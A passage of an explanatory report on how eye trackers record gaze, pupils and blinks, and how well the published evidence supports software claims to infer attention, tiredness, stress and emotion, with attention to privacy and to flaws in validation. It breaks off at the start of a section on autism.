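# Inferring stress, emotion and mental disorders from eye movements, and the privacy harms

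## What eye trackers record and how software turns it into a label

Eye tracking measures where a person looks and how their eyes move. In 1879 the French ophthalmologist Louis Émile Javal noticed that a reader's eyes stop and jump along a line of text instead of moving smoothly across it. The psychologist Edmund Huey later recorded these jumps with a kind of contact lens joined to an aluminium pointer. Eye trackers now use small cameras, which manufacturers build into headsets, some glasses and many cars. An ordinary phone or laptop camera can also track eyes, though less precisely. Researchers have trained software to infer attention, tiredness, stress, emotion, autism, schizophrenia and depression from the recordings.

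Regulators, data protection officers, engineers, journalists and buyers may have to judge whether a product that records eyes exposes its users' mental states. The answer depends on what the device records and how well the evidence supports the claims of detection. It also depends on who can get the data, what harm they could do with it, what the law says and which protections work.

A hypothetical free relaxation app for a virtual reality headset has 100,000 users. When they first open it, it asks to read their eyes "to adapt to your mood". That wording could describe an app that dims a forest scene when the user's eyelids droop and keeps no data, or one that scores every user for stress each evening and stores the scores under an account name. Telling the two apart first requires knowing what an eye tracker records and what software can infer from the data.

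### From a picture of the eye to a point on a screen

Eye data is everything an eye tracker records: where the eyes point, how they move, pupil size, blinks, and images of the eye itself. Most modern trackers are video cameras that use infrared light, according to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and software finds that reflection and the centre of the pupil in each image. The pupil and reflection move together when the head shifts a little, but the pupil moves relative to the reflection when the eye turns, so the distance between them shows where the eye is pointing.

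That direction is still slightly wrong, because the fovea, the patch of the retina that gives sharp vision, lies off the eye's optical axis. *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (Ghosh, Dhall and colleagues, 2021) gives the offset as 4–5° horizontally and about 1.5° vertically, and it can differ by up to 3° from one person to the next. Users therefore first look at a few dots in known positions so that the software can work out a personal correction, a step called calibration.

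Engineers state the remaining error as an angle. One degree is about one centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy (how close the reported gaze is to the true one), precision (how much the reported gaze jitters while the eye stays still) and data loss (the share of expected measurements that never arrive) in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*. They report an error of about 0.5° for the video trackers in their own laboratory. Eye-tracking glasses had errors of 1.7° to 3.4° in one of their studies, too large to tell whether a person looked at the eyes or the mouth of someone sitting a metre and a half away. Laboratory trackers take about 50 to 2,000 samples a second.

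Under good conditions, headsets can come close to the accuracy of laboratory eye trackers. In *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation*, Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) had the same 30 students look at a jumping dot in three headsets. The median error was 1.04° on the Meta Quest Pro, which recorded 90 samples a second, and 1.50° on the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 2.41° on the HTC Vive Focus Vision, which recorded about 120. *Exploring eye-hand coordination in central field loss with virtual reality* repeats HTC's own figure for the Vive Pro Eye, 0.5° to 1.1°, which covers only the central 20° of the view. When Chernysh and colleagues left out the outermost dots, that headset's error was 0.99°, which agrees fairly well with HTC's figure. Later in the session, with a darker background, the Vive Pro Eye's error over all the dots was 2.28°. The students used a chin rest throughout, unlike people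 using a headset at home.

Two other findings from that test matter more for inferring mood from a headset. The Quest Pro's recording sometimes stopped for seconds at a time, once for six seconds. And when the students shut their eyes on instruction, the Quest Pro still marked every sample as valid while the reported gaze wandered by almost 10°. Software that finds blinks by looking for invalid samples would have missed those closures. Figures like these also go out of date as software changes. Chernysh and colleagues cite a comparison in which a newer version of Meta's software cut the error from 1.07° to 0.79° on equivalent hardware.

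An ordinary camera records only a colour picture of the face, with no infrared reflection. WebGazer, the most widely used webcam tool in behavioural research according to *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?*, finds the pupils in that picture and calibrates on the user's mouse clicks, since people mostly look where they click. Methods for laptop, tablet and phone cameras have typical errors of roughly 3° to 14°, according to a review in *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus* (Hurtubise-Martin, Fass and colleagues, 2026). *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) measured errors of 10.3° to 13.6° with the 2016 version of WebGazer, and the error was smallest when people calibrated on the most points.

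*Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* (Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues, 2023) reports an error of 1.4° for a webcam tracker sampling 30 times a second, about half a degree worse than a laboratory tracker that recorded the same people simultaneously. The researchers had built the webcam system themselves. Their participants wore no glasses and went through a five-minute calibration, and the software interrupted the test whenever they moved their heads too far. Few users of a free app would accept the calibration and interruptions.

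On phones, *Eye Tracking for Everyone* (Krafka, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) estimated where people were looking with an average error of 1.71 cm without calibration and 1.34 cm with it. *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (2025) tested gaze control on an iPhone 16 Plus, whose front camera recorded 30 frames a second. Its targets were 4° wide, so three fitted across the screen and five down it, which gives a fair impression of how precisely a phone can locate its owner's gaze. Calibration is becoming less of an obstacle. *WEBEYETRACK* (2025) presents a tracker that runs in a web browser and adapts to each user from a handful of samples.

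The error is decisive when software tries to infer whether a user avoids looking at people's eyes. It matters much less for counting blinks. It also matters much less for measuring the size of the eye's jumps, because a steady offset of 2° shifts the start and end of a jump by the same amount. The number of samples per second limits measurements of the timing and speed of movements more than this error does.

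### What the eyes do

A fixation is a short period when the eyes rest on one spot. It lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds on average, although some last only tens of milliseconds and others several seconds, according to *Understanding Eye Movement Signal Characteristics Based on Their Dynamical and Fractal Features*. A saccade is the rapid jump from one fixation to the next. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* gives a typical duration of 30 to 80 milliseconds and speeds between 30 and 500 degrees a second (°/s). Larger saccades are faster and take longer, and people see almost nothing during a saccade.

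Smooth pursuit is the slow movement of the eyes as they follow a moving object. People cannot produce it without something to follow, so a recording contains it only if something in view was moving, such as a drifting lantern in a relaxation app.

Blinks interrupt the signal. *Associations Between Eye-Movement Patterns, Pupil Dynamics, and the Interpretation*, a study of dental students reading an X-ray, classified eye closures of up to 330 milliseconds as spontaneous blinks and longer ones as deliberate.

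Pupils are roughly 2 mm wide in bright light and up to 8 mm in the dark. They narrow in response to brightness and when the eyes focus on something near, and they widen with arousal and mental effort (Mathôt, 2018, *Pupillometry*). Effort changes pupil size much less than light does, so inferring stress from pupils requires knowing how bright the scene was. Knowing this is easier with a headset than with a phone, because the headset's own display supplies nearly all the light.

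People can choose where to look next and can blink or shut their eyes on purpose, but they have little other control over their eyes. Liebling and Preibusch (2014), in *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World*, point out that a fleeting glance is hard to suppress, that deliberately controlling one's gaze soon becomes tiring, and that much of what eye data reveals comes from how people look rather than what they look at. People have the least control over their pupils. The autonomic nervous system, which also regulates heartbeat and digestion, sets pupil size, and *Translation directionality and the Inhibitory Control Model* treats it as beyond voluntary control. A user who can hide a mood from the relaxation app by speaking calmly would find it harder to hide that mood in their pupils.

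### From the recording to the label

A raw recording is a list of numbers giving horizontal and vertical position, time and often pupil size. Turning these numbers into a label such as "stressed" takes several steps, and people make choices at each one.

The first step is cleaning the data. Blinks and half-closed lids leave gaps, and head movements and reflections from glasses add noise. Chernysh and colleagues deleted 2.3% of the rows from the Quest Pro because those rows only repeated an earlier measurement. *Context matters during pick-and-place in VR* smoothed the signal by averaging over five successive samples, or about 40 milliseconds.

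Niehorster and colleagues describe how differences in data quality between two groups can mislead researchers if cleaning does not remove them. Recordings of young infants are noisier and have more gaps than those of older children. Software may divide the infants' fixations differently for that reason alone, and a researcher may then mistake a difference in data quality for a difference in development. The same mistake can happen when patients sit less still than the healthy volunteers they are compared with.

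Next, software splits the signal into fixations and saccades. The simplest and most common method uses speed, which is the distance between two successive samples divided by the time between them. Suppose a tracker takes 100 samples a second, one every 10 milliseconds, and the horizontal position of the gaze runs like this:

5.0°, 5.1°, 5.0°, 7.0°, 10.5°, 13.0°, 13.9°, 14.0°, 13.9°

The first step covers 0.1° in 0.01 seconds, a speed of 10°/s. The speeds for all eight steps are 10, 10, 200, 350, 250, 90, 10 and 10°/s. With a threshold of 45°/s, the middle four steps form a saccade that lasts 40 milliseconds, covers 8.9° and peaks at 350°/s. The samples on either side belong to fixations if, with the rest of the recording included, each fixation lasts long enough. A common minimum is 55 milliseconds.

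If the threshold is raised to 100°/s, the step at 90°/s drops out, and the same movement becomes a saccade of 30 milliseconds and 8.0°. If the threshold stays at 45°/s but the tracker is noisier, the reported position might jitter by 0.5° from one sample to the next while the eye is still. Each jitter then amounts to 50°/s, and the software breaks one fixation into a string of tiny saccades. A webcam that takes 30 samples a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, records this saccade in two or three steps and registers a top speed of 250°/s at best. Kaduk and colleagues consider speed-based splitting impractical at such rates, and *From zero to lab*, a guide to setting up a psychology laboratory, recommends at least 200 samples a second for general studies of cognition.

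Researchers have not agreed on the right thresholds. *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms* (Nir and Deouell, 2026) and *eSEE-d*, a dataset for recognising emotions from eye data, both used 45°/s and 55 milliseconds. The pick-and-place study used 60°/s. *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments* found that about 150°/s worked best for people who move about. *Vision toolkit part 2* (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no theory fixes these values and that the choice significantly changes the result.

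The choice of algorithm also affects the labels. Nir and Deouell ran seven algorithms on the same recordings of people looking at still pictures, and some consistently came closer than others to the judgement of human experts. The experts disagreed with each other too. One labelled 4.8% of the samples as smooth pursuit, while the other, who went through fewer of the recordings, labelled 0.9% that way, although the pictures contained no moving objects to follow.

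Many studies don't report which algorithm and thresholds they used to split the recording into fixations and saccades, which makes the choice a bigger problem. Of the 23 studies in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of how people look at machine-made images and text, nine named their algorithm and seven gave the thresholds. The *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* is a checklist of what to report, including the sampling rate, calibration, measurement error, processing steps and data loss. It can also be used as a list of questions for a vendor.

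The software then computes features from the fixations, saccades, blinks and pupil sizes. Features are summary numbers such as the average length of a fixation, the number of saccades per second, their peak speed, the blink rate, or the share of time spent looking at faces. This may reduce a minute of recording to a few dozen numbers. Some newer systems skip this step and work on the raw signal, which makes it harder for an outsider to find out what they rely on.

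Before software can learn from eye recordings, someone has to give each one a label, the category it is supposed to belong to. The label is only as good as the evidence behind it. "Stressed" may mean that a volunteer scored high on a questionnaire, or that the volunteer was doing timed mental arithmetic, whether or not that person found it stressful. For a disorder, the label usually rests on a clinician's diagnosis. A classifier that has learned to spot people doing arithmetic may not detect stress in a user who is worried about an unpaid bill.

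Differences between people's eye movements are easier to see when everyone does the same set task, such as following a moving dot. In passive recording, people do whatever they would have done anyway, and differences in what they were watching can hide the differences between the people.

The developer then uses the labeled recordings to train a classifier, the software that assigns recordings to categories. An algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its output matches the labels as often as possible. Finally, the developer tests the classifier on recordings it was not trained on.

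### What the accuracy figures measure

A classifier's test results can be misleading if the same people's recordings were used in training, because eye movements differ enough from person to person to identify someone. Liebling and Preibusch report that in a 2012 competition, in which people followed a jumping dot, the best entries identified the right person 58% to almost 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a stress study, each volunteer might contribute ten recordings, all with the same label, of which the developer uses eight for training and two for testing. The classifier can then label the test recordings correctly by recognising the volunteer, without having learned anything about stress. Testing only on people whose recordings were not used in training prevents this. External validation is a stricter test, in which the developer tries the finished classifier on people recruited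 separately, in another place or at a later time, often with a different device.

The counts below are invented. They show how one stress classifier might fare in three tests, each on 100 stressed and 100 calm people.

| People in the test | Stressed people flagged | Calm people left unflagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people as in training, other recordings | 96 | 95 | 0.99 |
| New people from the same study | 80 | 90 | 0.93 |
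| People whom another laboratory recruited | 68 | 75 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, which is 80% in the second row. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. It is 90% in the second row because the test wrongly flagged 10 of the 100 calm people.

Improving one of those two numbers usually worsens the other. A classifier normally gives each person a score, and the developer picks the score above which it raises a flag. With a lower cut-off, the classifier in the second row might catch 90 of the stressed people but also raise 20 false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. With 100 people in each group there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.93 means the stressed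 person has the higher score in 9,300 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row of the table, but the third row is the relevant one for a product that strangers will use at home. Even that row gives little indication of the share of flags that will be correct (the positive predictive value), because that share also depends on how common the condition is among users.

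### What eye data might reveal

In 2020 Kröger and colleagues reviewed what researchers, patent applicants and companies had inferred from eye data. The inferences included a person's identity, age, gender and ethnic background; personality traits, skills and preferences, including sexual preferences; mental workload, emotions, sleepiness and drunkenness; and drug habits and physical illness. They also included autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and depression, along with bipolar, anxiety, binge-eating, obsessive-compulsive, post-traumatic stress and borderline personality disorders.

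An item's presence on this list is weak evidence that the relaxation app could detect it. For many of the disorders, research has found that the eyes of patients as a group behave differently from other people's. Such a difference can be real but too small to show whether a particular user has the disorder. Kröger and colleagues also deliberately included methods that were still under research. The clinical methods had not become routine by 2026. *Gaze and Eye-Tracking Perspectives for Psychological Research* (Mele and Federici, 2026), a review of 70 publications, called them investigational and unsuited to diagnosis on their own.

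Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that the same reaction can have different causes. A long look at a face may express liking, aversion, confusion or recognition, and a pupil may widen from pain, interest, anger or a change in the light. They also acknowledge that many of the methods they cite had worked only in controlled laboratory conditions and had not been tested in the real world. However, they add that device makers and platform companies with access to consumers' eye data probably have more training data, expertise and money than the academics whose results they reviewed. If so, published accuracy could understate what such a company can do.

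## Judging claims to detect attention, tiredness, stress and emotion

Some mental states show in the eyes more directly than others. A sleepy person's eyelids droop, and software can measure that from the image. Stress affects the eyes only through the nervous system, which also widens the pupils in dim light or during difficult mental arithmetic. No eye movement is unique to sadness. The less directly a state shows in what the camera records, the more evidence a vendor needs to support a claim to detect it.

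### Attention and tiredness

The simplest measure of attention is where people look. A headset that tracks gaze to within one or two degrees can tell whether a user is watching a drifting lantern or looking at the exit button. Besides the gaze data, the software needs only a record of what was on the display, so a claim to detect attention this way depends mostly on the tracker's accuracy.

People's eyes can rest on a page while their thoughts are elsewhere. To train software to detect this, researchers interrupt people to ask whether their mind was wandering, and use the answers as labels. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2019) did this in *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, using inexpensive commercial eye trackers with 135 high-school students learning biology from a computer tutor. They measured the software's performance by F1, which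 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The software scored 0.59 on new students, compared with 0.24 for guessing.

A later live test on 39 more students gave an F1 of 0.40, and Hutt and colleagues attributed the drop to how the live version handled missing data. Headsets also miss data, as the gaps in the Meta Quest Pro's recordings show. An F1 of 0.40 could mean that the software catches four in ten episodes of mind wandering and that six in ten of its alarms are false. That might be good enough for tutoring software that repeats a paragraph after each alarm, but it is far too inaccurate for a report on an individual pupil.

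Tiredness is easier to detect because it shows in the eyelids. A common measure is PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure), the share of time the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Suppose an alert person blinks 15 times in a minute and the lids cover the pupil for a tenth of a second each time. The total is 1.5 seconds, or 2.5% of the minute. Late at night, the same person might close their eyes only 12 times a minute but for 0.7 seconds each time, a total of 8.4 seconds, or 14%. Counting blinks would miss this increase, since the person blinked less often.

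In *PERCLOS*, Dinges and Grace (1998) tested this measure of eyelid closure for the US Federal Highway Administration. Volunteers stayed awake for 42 hours and regularly took a test of how quickly they responded to a signal. PERCLOS followed their lapses more closely than the other drowsiness measures or the volunteers' own ratings of their sleepiness did. The label is unusually strong because it is based on people's performance rather than their reports of how they felt. Makers of driver-monitoring cameras have since adopted measures of eyelid closure.

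The measure also works with simple equipment. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures 21 of them during a 0.7-second closure, and the measure needs no calibration. So if the relaxation app dims the forest when the user's eyelids droop, its claim to detect sleepiness has good support, provided the software examines the eyelids themselves rather than just looking for gaps in the recording.

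The evidence that gaze itself reveals tiredness in a headset is weaker. *Deep Learning-Based Visual Fatigue Detection Using Eye Gaze Patterns in VR* (2025) compared tired and rested users and found that the tired group's gaze varied more in position and direction. The difference was statistically significant for one eye (p = 0.04 on both measures) but not for the other (p = 0.20 and 0.33). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one. With four comparisons, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.0125, and all four were above that. The tired group had also rated themselves sleepier before the session, so the study partly compared people who arrived tired with people who arrived rested. An app that claims to notice its users becoming tired would have to follow the same people over time.

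### Stress and mental effort

*Classifying mental stress from eye tracking data* (Laut, Dorschky and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which stress acts on the body. The fast route releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the slow route releases cortisol, a hormone that typically peaks about 20 minutes after the stressful event. The pupil responds to the fast route. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, widens the pupil, and the parasympathetic nervous system, which is more active at rest, narrows it.

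Mental effort and dim light also widen the pupil, so a change in its size is hard to interpret. Suppose a user's pupils widen from 4.0 mm to 4.4 mm in the first ten minutes of using the relaxation app. The user may have remembered an unpaid bill or started working out how many days of leave they have left, or the sun may have set in the virtual forest. Any of these could explain the 10% increase.

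Researchers usually express pupil size as a change from the person's own baseline, as in that 10%. This corrects for natural differences in pupil size between people, but not for changes in the scene after the baseline is measured. *Stressful urban walks*, a study of people walking through virtual streets and parks, therefore had to correct pupil size for brightness as well. Laut and colleagues note that earlier work could separate the effects of mental effort and light only under tightly controlled lighting and with a fixed task.

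Blinking may help to tell mental effort from distress. According to Laut and colleagues, people often blink less when they think hard and more when they are emotionally stressed. The review *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* also reports that people blinked more for a while after seeing emotional billboards or a simulated car crash. But these are average tendencies, and a user can be worried and thinking hard at the same time.

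Software detects even mental effort, a fairly modest target, only moderately well in people whose data it was not trained on. *Towards Intelligent VR Training* (Nasri, 2025) reports 84% accuracy from eye data recorded in a headset. The data came from 19 people, ten of whom had rated their task as mentally demanding. If each person counted once, 84% is about 16 people out of 19, and one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy by five percentage points. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 94%. A second algorithm reached only 72% on the same data.

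*Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) reviews earlier work and considers a dataset from HP Labs the most robust one recorded with headsets. On that dataset, the best accuracy for telling high effort from low in new people was 70%, even though the software had skin conductance (a measure of sweating) as well as gaze. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two categories were equally common. The review also warns that many published classifiers were trained and tested on recordings from the same people, and that accuracy drops sharply in studies that test on new people.

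Researchers can reliably make people stressed. The best-known method is the Trier Social Stress Test, which also works in a virtual reality headset. In the version that *Anticipation of Stress and Relaxation Dynamically Impacts Sleep* describes, participants stand in front of a recorded panel of three professors and spend five minutes explaining why they are the ideal candidate for their dream job. They then count backwards from 2023 in steps of 17 for another five minutes, starting again after every mistake. Linnig, Seel and colleagues (2025) offer a free headset version in *Open TSST VR*. They measured people's feelings, hormones and heart rates during the test and during an active control task, with 50 men in the first of two studies. *A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks* sorts other headset tasks by type. These rely on threatening surroundings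 or on mental puzzles such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while the word spells a different colour.

Hormones and questionnaires can confirm that the participants were stressed, but if the calm recordings come from people sitting quietly, a classifier may have learned only to detect arithmetic. The calm group should instead do a similar task with nobody judging them, known as an active control task. A regulator who reads "validated with the Trier test" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask what the calm group was doing.

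Laut and colleagues show that results can depend a lot on the setting. They trained the same types of neural network on two datasets, using only eye data, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. In the first dataset, footballers wearing an HTC Vive Pro Eye played goalkeeper in a virtual penalty shoot-out. They faced 20 kicks in a calm condition and 20 in a stressful one, which added a memory task, feedback on their performance and competition. An earlier analysis of their saliva had confirmed that the second condition was stressful. Of 30 players, 27 gave usable recordings. Using data from the five seconds before each kick, the best network reached an average F1 of 96%, and the best one using only pupil size reached 89%.

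These are very good results for new people, with constant lighting and the same task for everyone. But the stressed players were also memorising a list, which may well have changed how they moved their eyes. The study's design can't rule out that the network detected the effort of remembering rather than stress, and Laut and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty may influence the signals.

The second dataset, ForDigitStress, came from a simulated job interview. Of the 40 participants, 19 had eye recordings, and 15 of those had enough usable data. The device recorded only one eye, 25 times a second, without calibration, so the networks had to rely on pupil size. The labels were based on the participants' own reports, the content of the interview and cortisol in their saliva. The best average F1 on this dataset was 58%.

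Laut and colleagues also report a much higher figure of 81% for the interviews, an F1 score weighted by how common each category is. However, 5,653 of the 6,346 five-second stretches in the data were calm, so software that labelled every stretch "calm" would score about 84% on this measure while detecting no stress. On the unweighted measure it would score about 47%, some ten points below the best network. When one category is much more common than the other, a buyer should ask what software would score if it always gave the same answer.

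Poorer equipment seems to explain little of the gap between the two datasets. When Laut and colleagues reduced the goalkeeper recordings to 25 samples a second from one eye and left out some of the cleaning, the pupil-based F1 fell only from 89% to 87%. They attribute the rest of the gap to several causes, including the task, the missing calibration, the rarity of the stressed category and the small number of people.

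Adding other signals may make up some of the loss. In the study that collected the interviews, accuracy was 70% with pupil data alone and 92% with heart rate, skin conductance, posture, voice and facial movements added. The comparison is rough because only 19 of the 40 participants had eye data. Still, a headset or watch that records several of these signals could support a stronger inference than eye tracking alone.

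Several older studies report higher accuracies for eye data. A study of simulated driving, which Laut and colleagues list alongside their own, reached 95% with 44 people. It split the data by sample rather than by person, so the classifier could recognise drivers from its training data. Another study, with 20 people driving in virtual reality, reached 89% from eye data and may have had the same flaw.

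The relaxation app resembles the job interview more than the penalty shoot-out. Its users sit at home, do whatever they like and may never calibrate the headset. An evening stress score based on pupil size would deserve little trust unless the developer had tested it on new people in those conditions, using stress labels based on something other than the task.

### Emotion

Psychologists often describe a feeling on two scales. Arousal is how strong the feeling is, and valence is how pleasant it is. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while contentment is pleasant and low in arousal.

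Pupil size mainly reflects arousal. Mele and Federici report that the pupil widens with the intensity of an emotion, whether the stimulus is pleasant or unpleasant. A wide pupil alone can't show whether a user enjoyed what they saw. To infer valence, software also needs other features, such as what people look at, how often they blink or how long their fixations last.

Some results seem to contradict this. *MVRS* (2025) describes a neural network that used the eSEE-d recordings, in which 48 people watched ten emotional videos. From eye data alone, it distinguished positive from non-positive feelings with 92% accuracy, but low from medium arousal with only 81%. However, people who watch the same video look at the same things in the same light, so with only ten videos the software may learn to recognise each video and infer the label from it.

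Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for that problem in *Context-Aware Topological Distillation Graph Network for Asymmetric EEG-Eye Movement Emotion Recognition*. They used SEED and SEED-IV, two widely used sets of eye and EEG recordings (EEG measures brain activity with electrodes on the scalp) of people watching film clips. SEED has eye data for 12 people and sorts its clips into positive, neutral and negative. SEED-IV has 15 people and sorts 72 clips into happy, sad, frightening and neutral. All the tests were on people who were not in the training data. One test used the same clips as the training data, and the other used clips that were not in it.

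| Signals | SEED, same clips | SEED, new clips | SEED-IV, same clips | SEED-IV, new clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Brain alone | 64% | 63% | 43% | 40% |
| Eyes alone | 75% | 63% | 72% | 58% |
| Eyes and brain | 85% | 77% | 76% | 62% |

Accuracy from eye data alone fell by 12 to 14 percentage points when the clips were new, while accuracy from brain signals fell by three at most. Shi and colleagues accept that part of the eye-based accuracy is specific to the clips, and note that the pupil responds to a clip's brightness as well as to arousal. Even on new clips, eye-based accuracy was still well above chance. For the four emotions, eye data alone came within five points of eye and brain data combined, so a headset without electrodes would lose little accuracy.

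Accuracy varied widely between people. With familiar clips, the eyes-only software was right on average 75% of the time on SEED and 72% on SEED-IV, but 57% and 45% for the person it handled worst in each dataset. Poor recordings also lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues added random noise as large as the signals' own normal variation, eyes-only accuracy fell to 58% on SEED and 49% on SEED-IV.

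A system can score much higher when it is tested on people whose data it was trained on. *LibEMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-ran ten published methods for recognising emotion from brain signals combined with other signals, all under the same rules. On the SEED dataset, the best method reached 82% when trained on other clips from the same person and session, while the best method on new people reached 57%. On SEED-V, which covers 16 people and five emotions, the pattern reversed, with 35% on familiar people and 46% on new ones. This is probably because each SEED-V session has only 15 clips, and the roughly nine used for training are too few to learn five emotions from.

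The same benchmark shows how far a published figure can drop when others retest a method. The original paper on a method called MCAF reported 96% on SEED for familiar people. Liu and colleagues got 88% when they followed its procedure, and 52% under their common rules, which set aside separate data for choosing the best version of the software. Many researchers skip that step and report the best score on the test data.

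Shi and colleagues reached 85% on new people in SEED, while Liu and colleagues reached 57%, but the two teams prepared the data differently. Among other differences, Shi and colleagues scaled each person's signals against that person's whole session, including the part they then used to test the software. This scaling did not use the labels, but it did require a stock of recordings from each new person. A researcher who meets a volunteer once may not have that, but a company whose users put on its headset every evening under the same account does. As far as this factor goes, the 85% figure may therefore be closer to what such a company could achieve.

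The labels are another weakness. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) points out that viewers in SEED-IV rated their emotions after every clip, but the label came from the category the researchers had given the clip. A viewer who found a sad scene dull is still labelled sad. Liu and colleagues see clip labels as an advantage because they are clean and have clear boundaries. They contrast these labels with those in DEAP, a dataset in which 32 people rated their own arousal and valence after watching music videos. No method exceeded 56% on DEAP when choosing between two categories for new people. DEAP has heart, skin and other body signals but no eye tracker, so it can't show how well eye movements would work. But it does suggest that predicting what people say they feel is much harder than predicting which kind of clip they are watching, and a product that claims to read moods needs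 to do the harder task.

Some newer datasets distinguish the emotion people show from the emotion they feel. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025) presents recordings of the faces and eyes of 121 people watching 28 clips, with separate labels for each. Other datasets combine headset recordings with self-reports, such as VREED, in which 34 people experienced 12 virtual scenes.

For *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) recorded 43 people, aged 19 to 29, wearing Meta's research glasses, Project Aria. The participants watched nine film clips and then did seven activities, which included playing Jenga, painting, eating unpleasant jelly beans and writing a letter to someone they had lost. After each clip or activity, they rated their arousal and valence and divided 100% among eight emotions and "neutral". The researchers tested the software on people it had not been trained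 on and scored it by F1.

The best signals from the glasses matched or beat the body sensors (a chest belt, a breathing belt and a skin sensor), which people would have to put on deliberately. For high against low arousal, gaze direction scored 0.78 and pupil size 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the body sensors together and 0.64 for guessing. On valence, pupil size scored 0.73 and gaze direction 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the body sensors and 0.55 for guessing. For the choice among nine, pupil size scored 0.34 and all the signals from the glasses together 0.46, compared with 0.24 for the body sensors and 0.11 for guessing.

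The glasses may have picked up people's activity or the lighting rather than their emotions. Head movement alone scored 0.44 on the nine options, almost as high as all the data from the glasses combined, and different activities involve different head movements. Jammot and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that head movement worked better during the clips, when everyone was doing the same thing. The lighting problem is harder to dismiss. Pupil size did best at detecting fear, scoring 0.48, but one of the activities was a horror game set in dark woods, and a dark screen would have widened the players' pupils whether or not they were afraid.

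### Whether the body reveals which emotion a person feels

Better datasets would not answer a more basic objection, that emotions may not have recognisable bodily signs. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues raised this objection about facial expressions in 2019. Many people believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have their own expression. Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, found that typical studies miss how differently people express and interpret emotions in real life. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study in which actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and similar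 expressions did not reliably go with one emotion.

Psychologists still have the same dispute about the rest of the body. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020) uses the term "fingerprints hypothesis" for the idea that each emotion has a characteristic pattern in the autonomic nervous system, which also controls the pupil. Some theorists think this pattern is fixed and that any variation is noise. Others allow it to vary as long as a typical form remains. Barrett's side holds that variation is part of what an emotion is. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2023) describes one camp that thinks the autonomic system simply turns on and off, and another that thinks each emotion has its own pattern because it once helped people survive by responding to a particular kind of danger or opportunity.

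A classifier's success at telling emotions apart does not settle whether each emotion has a biological signature. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) explains that researchers who treat such success as evidence of a signature begin with a list of emotions and choose clips that differ as much as possible. The classifier may only have learned the differences that the researchers put there.

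Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that software can be useful without a signal unique to each emotion. After decades of searching had failed to find one brain region for each emotion, *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) looked for statistical patterns spread across many regions. Even a single weak signal can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils widen in 70% of frightening moments and in 35% of all others, and that one moment in ten is frightening. A widened pupil then raises the chance that the person is afraid from 10% to 18%. The guess "afraid" would still be wrong about four times in five, but software can combine many such signals.

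Among claims about the eyes, the objection is strongest against those that infer a named emotion from pupil size, because a pupil can only widen or narrow, while a face can take many shapes. It is weak against claims about drowsiness, which don't involve emotion categories. It is also weak against estimates of arousal under constant light, because measuring how strongly someone reacts doesn't require a distinct pattern for each emotion.

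The reply also has experimental support. When tested on new people and new clips, a model using only eye data picked the correct emotion category out of four 58% of the time, more than twice the rate expected by chance. But those clips came from the same carefully selected collection as the training clips, and people at home often feel a little bored, worried and amused at once. A company would have to show that its statistical signal still holds under those conditions.

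Context could help software infer the cause of a wide pupil, which is ambiguous on its own. A headset maker can record what was on the display and what sounds were playing. If a user's pupils widen just after a figure jumps out of the dark, fear is a much better guess than mental arithmetic. Much of that guess would come from the scene rather than the eyes. A buyer can test this by asking how accurate the software is when given only the scene.

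## Judging claims to detect autism

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, and usually involves repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Clinicians diagnose it by observing the child and interviewing the parents. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (Jones, Klaiman and colleagues, 2023) notes that half of the parents of autistic children have concerns by the time the child is 18 months old, but the median age at diagnosis in the United States is four to five years. Long waits for specialists contribute to the delay, so researchers have looked for a quick test that a technician could run.

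A specialist's diagnosis is a more reliable label than the emotion a film clip is supposed to cause, so doubts about autism detection mostly concern how researchers chose the children and tested the software.

### How autistic children look at people and patterns

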